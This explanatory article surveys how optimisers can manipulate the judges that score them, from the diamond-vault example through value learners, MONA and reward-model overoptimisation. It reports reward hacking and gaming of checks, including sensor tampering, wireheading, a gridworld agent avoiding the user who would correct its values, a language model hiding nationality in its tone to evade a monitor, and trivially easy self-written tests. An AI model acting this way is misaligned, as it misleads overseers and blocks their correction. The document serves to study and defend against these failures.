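# Learned evaluators and simulated human deliberation as judges of what an AI brings about

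## How an optimiser can manipulate the judge of its results

People who train AI systems usually need a person, a program, or a model that has learned to predict human approval to score the results. An AI that searches hard for high scores may find ways to get them without producing good results. Some proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, address this problem by changing the judge. Some use a learned evaluator, a model of human preferences that the AI is supposed to be unable to influence. Others use simulated human deliberation, a computed or predicted version of a person or group thinking the question through, often with unlimited time.

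*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI guarding a diamond in a vault to study how to get a model to report what it knows. The AI runs the vault's security system, which has a camera and too many moving parts for a person to operate well. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that the camera would show afterwards. People rate examples of this predicted footage, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage gets a high rating from the second model.

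An optimiser is a system that searches for actions or outputs that score highly by some measure. Here it consists of the search procedure and the predictor it relies on. The judge, which other writers call an evaluator or a grader, is whatever assigns the score, in this case the rating model and, behind it, the people who supplied the ratings. The diamond's owner wants the diamond itself to be safe, but the score reflects its safety only as far as the footage and the judge allow.

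### Four routes to an undeserved score

Tampering means changing the judge or the record of its score. Suppose the rating model scores each night's real footage in the morning and writes the result to a file, and the AI aims for a high number in that file. Then overwriting the file gets a higher number than any plan that stops robbers, and so does rewriting the rating model or bribing the people whose verdict counts.

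Evidence manipulation leaves the judge alone and controls what the judge sees, so that a bad outcome looks good. Christiano and colleagues describe a security system that guards a diamond. They worry that a sequence of actions too complicated for anyone to follow might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is gone. They call the second trick sensor tampering, and it counts as evidence manipulation because the camera supplies the judge's evidence but is not part of the judge. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a robber who swaps the diamond between two frames of video for an object that reflects light in the same way. If the footage is identical with or without the swap, a judge who has only the footage must give both outcomes the same score, however clever the judge is. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible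 to install many independent sensors, but they expect that sufficiently sophisticated plans could defeat them all. They also dislike a situation in which the owner keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

In error exploitation, the optimiser finds an outcome that the judge rates too highly, without corrupting the judge or falsifying its evidence. For example, a rating model might give too much weight to glitter because the safe diamonds in its training pictures always glittered under the pedestal lamp. It could then score a plan that turns the lamp up and leaves the vault door open above one that shuts the door, even though the footage clearly shows the open door.

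Influence on formation means steering how the judge develops its standards, through its training data or its deliberation, before it is finished. If the vault's AI is already at work while people are still rating footage, its choice of plans determines which nights they see. It could produce a long run of uneventful nights with a green light on the console, and the rating model might come to treat the green light as a sign of safety. If the judge is a simulated person, the AI could choose which facts and arguments reach them first. Neither method alters the finished judge, which still works as built.

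A defence against one kind of manipulation can be useless against another. Write-protecting a file prevents the first kind of tampering but doesn't stop an optimiser from using a fake diamond, and better cameras don't help if the judge overvalues glitter. Unlike the others, error exploitation requires no hostile act or plan to deceive. Ordinary search is enough to produce it, for a statistical reason that isn't specific to AI.

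### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to rank first if its value has been overestimated. In the paper's own example, quoted on the EA Forum (a discussion site), three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With thirty such options, the average disappointment is about 2.0.

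Real differences between the options weaken the effect, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. When that distance is one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

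In a simple model of the vault, each plan's score is V + X, where V is the plan's true value and X is the judge's error. V and X are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best score among 1,000 plans averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. V and X contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winning plan's true value therefore averages about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error.

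This result is milder than the word "curse" suggests. Although its score was misleading, the winner is worth 2.3, compared with an average of zero for a plan picked at random and 3.2 for the plan a perfect judge would have found. The score is also a poor guide to the quality of the judge. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the winning score would rise to about 7.2, while the winner's true value would fall to about 1.4.

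Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that treats each estimate as noisy and moves it towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the example with equal spreads, this halves every score. The correction removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same plan wins. It can change the choice when the chooser knows that some estimates are noisier than others and discounts those more heavily. *Embedded Agency* (2019) classes the curse as one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. It treats this form as the easiest to beat because Bayesian reasoning deals with it in principle, but notes that the necessary calculation is often infeasible.

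All of this arithmetic depends on the shape of the bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. A plan with a score of 6 could be excellent (V = 3) with a large error (X = 3), or average (V = 0) with an enormous error (X = 6). Under normal distributions, the first combination is about 8,000 times as likely as the second, so a very high score is good evidence of a good plan.

Errors can instead have heavy tails, which means that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In this example, an error is as likely to be too high as too low, and the chance that its size exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. This reverses the comparison, making the average plan with the enormous error about 11 times as likely as the excellent plan with the large one. The table shows how the errors affect the winner as the search widens, with true values following the standard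 normal distribution throughout. For the heavy-tailed errors, it gives the median winning score because a few gigantic values would dominate the mean.

| Plans compared | Normal errors: mean winning score | Normal errors: winner's mean true value | Heavy-tailed errors: median winning score | Heavy-tailed errors: winner's mean true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 9 | 0.4 |
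| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 27 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 850 | below 0.01 |

With normal errors, more search gives a better plan. With heavy-tailed errors, the search selects the winner almost entirely for its error, and a search through a million plans does no better than a random pick. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which considers all options that score above some threshold. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the expected true value of these options falls back to the average over all options as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

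Both theorems assume that error and true value are independent, but Kwa and colleagues think that real judges violate this assumption. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), power-law errors (the type in the table) can also make the score and the goal negatively correlated, so that raising the score does harm rather than just wasting the search.

Whether a particular judge has heavy-tailed errors has to be measured, but the vault example suggests how they could arise. A thicker door or a faster alarm raises the footage's rating a little, while a plan that controls what the camera shows can raise it to the top of the scale. The calculation also favours the judge by assuming that the 1,000 plans are drawn at random, when an optimiser with a good model of the judge can search for its errors directly.

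### A judge out of reach

The proposals all call for a judge that the optimiser's actions cannot affect and that is wise enough for its errors not to matter. To protect the judge, a designer can freeze a learned model before the AI begins to act, or define the score by something that no action could alter, such as an answer that a person wrote last year or the output of a mathematically specified computation. To make the judge wiser, the designer gives it more knowledge, more time to think, or more colleagues to consult.

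Keeping the judge away from the optimiser works well against tampering. Making the judge wiser is meant to stop the optimiser from exploiting its errors, but researchers disagree about how well this works, and some hold that no judge stays reliable under a strong enough search. Evidence manipulation can defeat both safeguards, because a judge with a thousand years to study the footage still cannot tell a real diamond from a fake that looks identical in every frame. A long deliberation may even make the fourth route easier, since it offers more points at which a well-placed argument could mislead the judge.

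The idea of deferring to wiser judgement, known as indirect normativity, is older than these designs. It means defining an AI's goal as what people would conclude under better conditions for thinking, instead of listing values outright. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for it in *Superintelligence* (2014). He worried that people may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest, so any list they wrote for a very powerful AI could lock in their mistakes. In the best-known version, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such an AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It should act on those wishes only where they converge and agree.

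In Yudkowsky's starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky calls box B his volition, because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. Harder questions take the extrapolated Fred further from the real one, and Yudkowsky names three quantities to track: spread (how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is), muddle (how far it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to Fred as he is now). As these grow, the AI should become more reluctant to act, and it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

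Yudkowsky's scheme does not specify how the extrapolation works. He describes the AI as taking in what it knows about Fred, doing "something complicated", and producing an estimate of Fred's volition. He concedes that calling a process extrapolation guarantees nothing, since one could say the same of a process that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves. The result therefore depends on who or what carries out the extrapolation, and on whether the optimiser can influence it. Formal proposals from 2012 onwards try to specify the computation, person or model that gives the verdict.

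Three questions apply to any such judge, from a neural network that predicts ratings to a simulated philosopher with unlimited time. What is the judge, described precisely enough to build or at least define? Which of the four routes to manipulation does its design block? And what assumptions does it depend on? It may depend, for example, on a model of a person staying faithful to that person over centuries of simulated thought, or on an AI being able to estimate the result of a computation too large for anyone to run.

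## A learned utility function applied to predicted outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and learns to act so that the total is large. The reward is an input, like a camera image, so an agent that can write its own inputs can also write its own rewards. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) worked out which kinds of agent would do so.

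Ring and Orseau imagine a delusion box, a programmable filter between the world and the agent's sensors. One part of each action goes out into the world and the other reprograms the box, which initially passes everything through unchanged. They compare four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which differ only in what they maximise.

An agent that maximises reward sets the box to output the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't have to be sure that a box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to a box existing, and r the average reward it expects if a box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box gives an expected average reward of at least p. Leaving it alone gives at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent could get full reward in every world without a box. Using the box therefore gives more expected reward whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5,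 the agent will use the box by the time p passes two thirds.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. Instead, a built-in function checks its observations against a goal and gives more credit for earlier success. This agent also uses the box, because faking the shortest sequence of observations that passes the check is usually quicker than reaching the goal. The prediction-seeking agent scores by correctly predicting its next observation, so it has the box produce monotonous observations. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because its score rises as observations rule out hypotheses about the world, and the output of a program it wrote itself rules out very few.

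Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and their result for the knowledge-seeking agent assumes that it already knows how its environment works. An agent that seeks only knowledge is also of little use to an owner who wants a diamond kept safe. The goal-seeking agent matters most for later proposals. It has a utility function instead of a reward, but it still cheats because that function depends only on observations.

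### Dewey's value learners

Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed replacing the reward signal with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. In the simplest version, the designer supplies a single function. The agent predicts the histories of actions and observations that could follow each available action, scores them, and takes the action with the highest expected score.

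If nobody can write the right function down, the agent can start with many candidates and learn from evidence which one is right. Dewey called such agents value learners. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives a clean form of the rule, in which the agent picks the action a with the highest value:

value(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u P(C(u) | w) × u(w) ]

Here w is a possible world (a complete course of events), and e is the evidence so far. P(w | e, a) is the probability of w if the agent takes action a. Each u is a candidate utility function, and u(w) is the score it gives w. C(u) is the claim that u is the correct candidate, and P(C(u) | w) is the probability of that claim given everything that happens in w, including what people say. The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for one world, and the outer sum averages over worlds.

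The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that delivers a sandwich either to the customer's home or to their workplace. Which utility function is correct depends on where the customer is. Suppose the drone assigns a 70% probability to the customer being at work, a delivery to the right place has a utility of 1, and a phone call subtracts 0.1. Flying straight to the workplace has an expected utility of 0.7. Calling first has an expected utility of 0.9, because whenever the customer answers, the drone learns which function is correct and flies to the right place. The agent therefore has a reason to learn what people want without being separately instructed to.

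This value learner gains nothing by overwriting a stored score, because the formula doesn't contain one. But if u depends only on observations, the agent can gain by altering those observations, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker can.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, discuss two solutions. One is to let the function read the entire history, including the agent's own actions, so that it can tell a diamond from a box reprogrammed to show a diamond. They prove that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. However, their example is a function that rewards the agent only if it takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops. Anyone who could write that function could have programmed the route directly.

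Bill Hibbard proposed the other solution, model-based utility functions, in 2012. An agent that plans ahead keeps an internal model of the state of the world and updates it partly from its observations. Hibbard applies the utility function to this modelled state. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera, its model contains a picture and tape but no diamond, and the utility function scores that state.

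This works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard's web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this, but replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler troubles than self-delusion, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair. The reply is fair, but an accurate model isn't enough, because the utility function also has to interpret the model correctly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in a state of affairs as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function made for one model would reward the opposite behaviour if applied to the other. If the function misinterprets some of the model's states, an agent can score well by getting into those states. And if no possible observation would reveal whether the diamond is real,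 training a model to predict observations doesn't reward it for keeping track of that.

### Scoring plans by today's function

An agent might also rewrite the function itself. Everitt and colleagues call the standard answer current-RF (reward function) optimisation, and think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in 2007. The agent simulates possible futures and scores every later state with the function it has now, even if the function will have changed by then. The reward for a future state S_t changes from R(S_t; Θ_t) to R(S_t; Θ_k), where k is the present moment and Θ stands for the function's settings.

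The test case is a gridworld, a toy environment of square cells, in which an agent pushes stones into a goal area. The designer wants +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the settings start out reversed. A user corrects them if the agent walks past, and the agent can flip either setting itself by standing on a particular tile. The table is for a case with one diamond and two rocks, and its totals include only the stones in the goal area at the end.

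| Plan | Goal area at the end | Score by the function then running | Score by today's function | Score by the intended function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid the user, push in the rocks | 2 rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond setting, push in everything | 2 rocks, 1 diamond | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Pass the user, push in the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

An ordinary reward maximiser flips the setting and collects a reward of 3. An agent that judges plans by today's function values that plan at only 1, because the flip adds nothing and the extra diamond counts against it, so the agent has no reason to tamper. But its best plan is now to collect rocks, as the designer mistakenly specified, and to avoid the one person who could correct the mistake.

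The agent avoids the user because it foresees that its later self would act on the corrected function. Everitt and colleagues also describe a second agent, which plans as if it would keep choosing by its current function even if the settings changed. This agent sees no disadvantage in meeting the user, so it takes the direct route past them. The user corrects the function, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on the circumstances, since the first agent protects its function against accidents and the second lets the user change it.

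Both results rest on assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can inspect the function, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to neural networks. Before the agent learns from a recorded step of experience, the method forecasts how training would go with and without that step and scores both forecasts with a frozen copy of the agent's present value estimate. The agent learns from the step only if doing so doesn't lower the score. In gridworlds and modified MuJoCo tasks (simulated physics problems), the agents avoided reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer didn't intend) and came close to a reference agent on the true reward. The filter is only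 as good as the value estimate it uses, so if the early estimate favoured rocks, the filter could throw out the experience that would correct it.

### An agent that manages its own lessons

A value learner is supposed to change its values, so it cannot simply protect the ones it has. Armstrong shows how badly this can go with an agent that gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which function is correct. Under Dewey's rule as written above, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Its best option without asking is to cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it asks.

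A small mistake in the formula reverses this. Suppose a designer writes P(C(u) | e, a) instead of P(C(u) | w), so that the probability of each function no longer depends on the answer the agent hears. The agent then judges all its futures by its present half-and-half values. The world in which it hears "cake" and bakes one is worth 0.5, and the world in which it hears "death" is worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent kills three people without asking.

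The correct formula has a subtler fault. If the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake", asking leads to one cake and a value of 1, while not asking keeps its even odds and gives an expected value of 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could instead produce three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3, and the agent would make sacrifices to get that answer. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection, which is influence on formation in the terms used for the vault. A capable agent could do it by ordinary means, such as asking leading questions, choosing whom to ask, or waiting until the respondent is tired.

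Armstrong's remedy, which he calls conservation of expected ethics, is that no action may change the expected probability that any given function is correct. An agent that can predict its future values must already hold them. The condition must hold given any fact, because otherwise statements that mix facts and values bring the problem back. If the agent expects to hear that "the moral option is the hard one", the odds between cake and death stay even, but hearing it still cuts the agent's expected value from 1.5 to 1. He admits that it isn't clear how to design an agent that meets this condition.

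He does give a construction for a more modest aim, an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When function v replaces function u, the agent receives a constant equal to what it expected to achieve under u minus what it expects under v. If those amounts are 3 and 1, it gets 2 in compensation and expects 3 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. The drawback is that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a small gain in what it values now. It also has no motive to maintain the machinery that updates its values, and might build helpers that lack it.

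Everitt and colleagues look instead for a learning process whose result the agent's actions cannot change. In one version, the agent optimises the function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Its actual actions can't change what that function would have been, but it can still try to learn more about it, perhaps by interrogating the user against their will. It may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. Another version learns the intended function directly from what people say and do. Since the agent never observes that function, it can't learn from experience how people's behaviour relates to it, so the designer has to supply a rule for inferring one from the other. A rule that treats people as roughly rational goes wrong once the agent has corrupted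 their answers.

All of these designs protect the function without making it a good one. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave open how to specify a good reward function. The agent still picks the future with the highest score, so it can still exploit errors in the function even when it cannot tamper with the function itself.

### Approval by foresight in training

Uesato and colleagues tested a related idea on trained agents in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). A user tells the agent how good an action is, but the action may corrupt the user's reply. With decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and asks about another, which it samples separately. If corruption adds the same amount to every reply, regardless of which action the agent asks about, the action that caused it gains no advantage. In a 3D environment, agents trained this way performed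 well without tampering. The theory depends on corruption being uniform, which Uesato and colleagues call a strong assumption, and the algorithms needed a lot of feedback.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) go further in *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) and remove later outcomes from training altogether. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to give this score without seeing what the action led to. If an early action sets up a trick that brings reward only later, training doesn't credit the action with that reward, so the overseer doesn't need to recognise the trick. The agent can still gain by making a single action look better to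 the overseer than it is.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote test cases for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the problem. With ordinary training, it wrote correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, and its code scored high in training but badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues had told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, which they think affected the learning in subtle ways.

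In the second environment, which concerned loans, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but expressed doubts about those of an otherwise identical English applicant. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the form, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without nationality.

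Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can therefore double its reward by using one box to block the camera's view. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, and the fully myopic agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with heavy noise some horizons gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

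The result depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job and measuring how well it did. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy detected the nationality. A wiser overseer can fail in the same way. They note that if the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

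MONA makes an agent less capable, because the agent won't learn good strategies whose value its overseer can't see. In the standard example, top players thought move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, in its second game against Lee Sedol, was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to find such a move, and they don't recommend it for the systems of 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected answers to the tests. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge, which may become a severe constraint with very capable agents.

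Little is known about how well MONA works with a learned overseer. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath (2026), an independent researcher, replaced the exact approval scores with the output of two trained classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking. In the data released with the original experiments, ordinary training ends with a 91.5% hacking rate, while MONA with exact approval has no hacking and behaves as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best run with learned approval also had no hacking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. His runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and he attributes the failures to too little training. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn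 to cheat at it. His overseer also includes a classifier for the hack itself, whereas MONA was attractive because the overseer wouldn't need to know what the hack looks like.

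## Reward models trained on human preferences

Heath's overseer was a small learned judge in a toy world. Companies that build chatbots train much larger ones, because nobody could pay people to grade every answer a language model produces in training. They collect a limited number of human judgements and train a neural network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer in other cases. Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

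### From comparisons to a score

An annotator reads a prompt x and two answers, and marks the better one. The reward model usually starts out as a language model itself. Its developers remove the last layer, which gives probabilities for the next word, and put in one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y. To get from scores to choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that one option beats another:

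P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training then adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log P(y_w beats y_l)

Here y_w is the answer the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected. If the network scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the next update changes the scores more. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so comparing two bad answers indicates which is less bad but not how bad either one is.

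Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

r(x, y) − λ log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

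π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave at the start, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the model's current answers is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence:

KL = Σ_y π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model is zero if nothing has changed. If the model now always gives an answer that it used to give once in 1,000 tries, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. The divergence is penalized because the reward model learned from answers much like the starting model's, and its scores are less trustworthy for answers that differ more from those.

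### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before higher scores go with worse answers. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of labels, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on nine tenths of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they treated as the true measure of quality.

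The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model's score set to zero, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the true score rises and β sets how soon it starts to fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5.

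| Answers sampled per prompt | KL divergence | d | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Most of the gain comes within the first 100 answers, and after the peak the score falls so slowly that nobody is likely to reach zero by sampling. But the proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the decline.

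The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, and the gain falls to zero at d = 7.4. The two methods aren't comparable at equal d, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimise. When the two methods are plotted against the proxy score, their curves look much alike, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher gold score.

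Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and its predictions held when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. These results are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of ten was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model much lower. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model, which stands in for the truth in these experiments, is itself a reward model with its own biases.

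### What moved the peak

Larger proxies did better. As proxy size grew, β shrank smoothly in both formulas, and for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size. A smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it to a greater distance, though the score still falls eventually. In the worked example, halving β to 0.1 would double both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs, so the best number of samples would rise from 1,400 to 200 billion.

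More data also helped, though less consistently. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but running through the same comparisons four times gave none. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at the peak or the gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a more capable optimiser might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner.

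Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean scaling law for data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

Their theoretical model explains why growth might be so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and a judge with no other information can do no better than pick the best of those. If true values follow a bell curve, the best of N draws lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, the arithmetic behind the optimiser's curse. Their upper bound on the gain is

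σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of K and the logarithm is smaller sets the limit. A developer should therefore let the permitted KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%, and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add 22%. The square-root form fitted clearly better than straight-line growth, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did about as well. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the law with human preferences or with a fully trained language model.

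Gao and colleagues blame the fall in the gold score mainly on answers unlike any in the training data, since independent bell-curve errors, as in the vault example, would never make it fall. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, for example, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the optimiser will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. This is error exploitation, in the terms used for the vault. They thought the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they expect that the laws may break down once models can. The gold model also doesn't capture the difference between what annotators choose and what they really want.

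Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula from the earlier *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of truth.

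### Ensembles and fresh labels

Different proxies may have different accidental flaws. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

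Suppose the five models score one answer 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another answer 1.5 each. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.8 against 1.5, because of one model that may be wrong. Taking the lowest score gives the first answer 1, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it 0.52. The second answer gets 1.5 both ways, so it ranks higher under either cautious rule.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among real annotators. With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 answers, they saw no over-optimisation under either cautious rule. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with single reward models, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Using the plain mean still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation,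 and adding a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01) eliminated it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance.

That is a strong result for a simple remedy, but they showed "no over-optimisation" only within the range they searched, and the five models differed in little except random variation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles beat single reward models, and did better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in later fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking survived because every member made the same mistake. Disagreement reveals an error only if some member of the ensemble doesn't share it, and models trained on the same annotators' judgments can all learn the annotators' mistakes.

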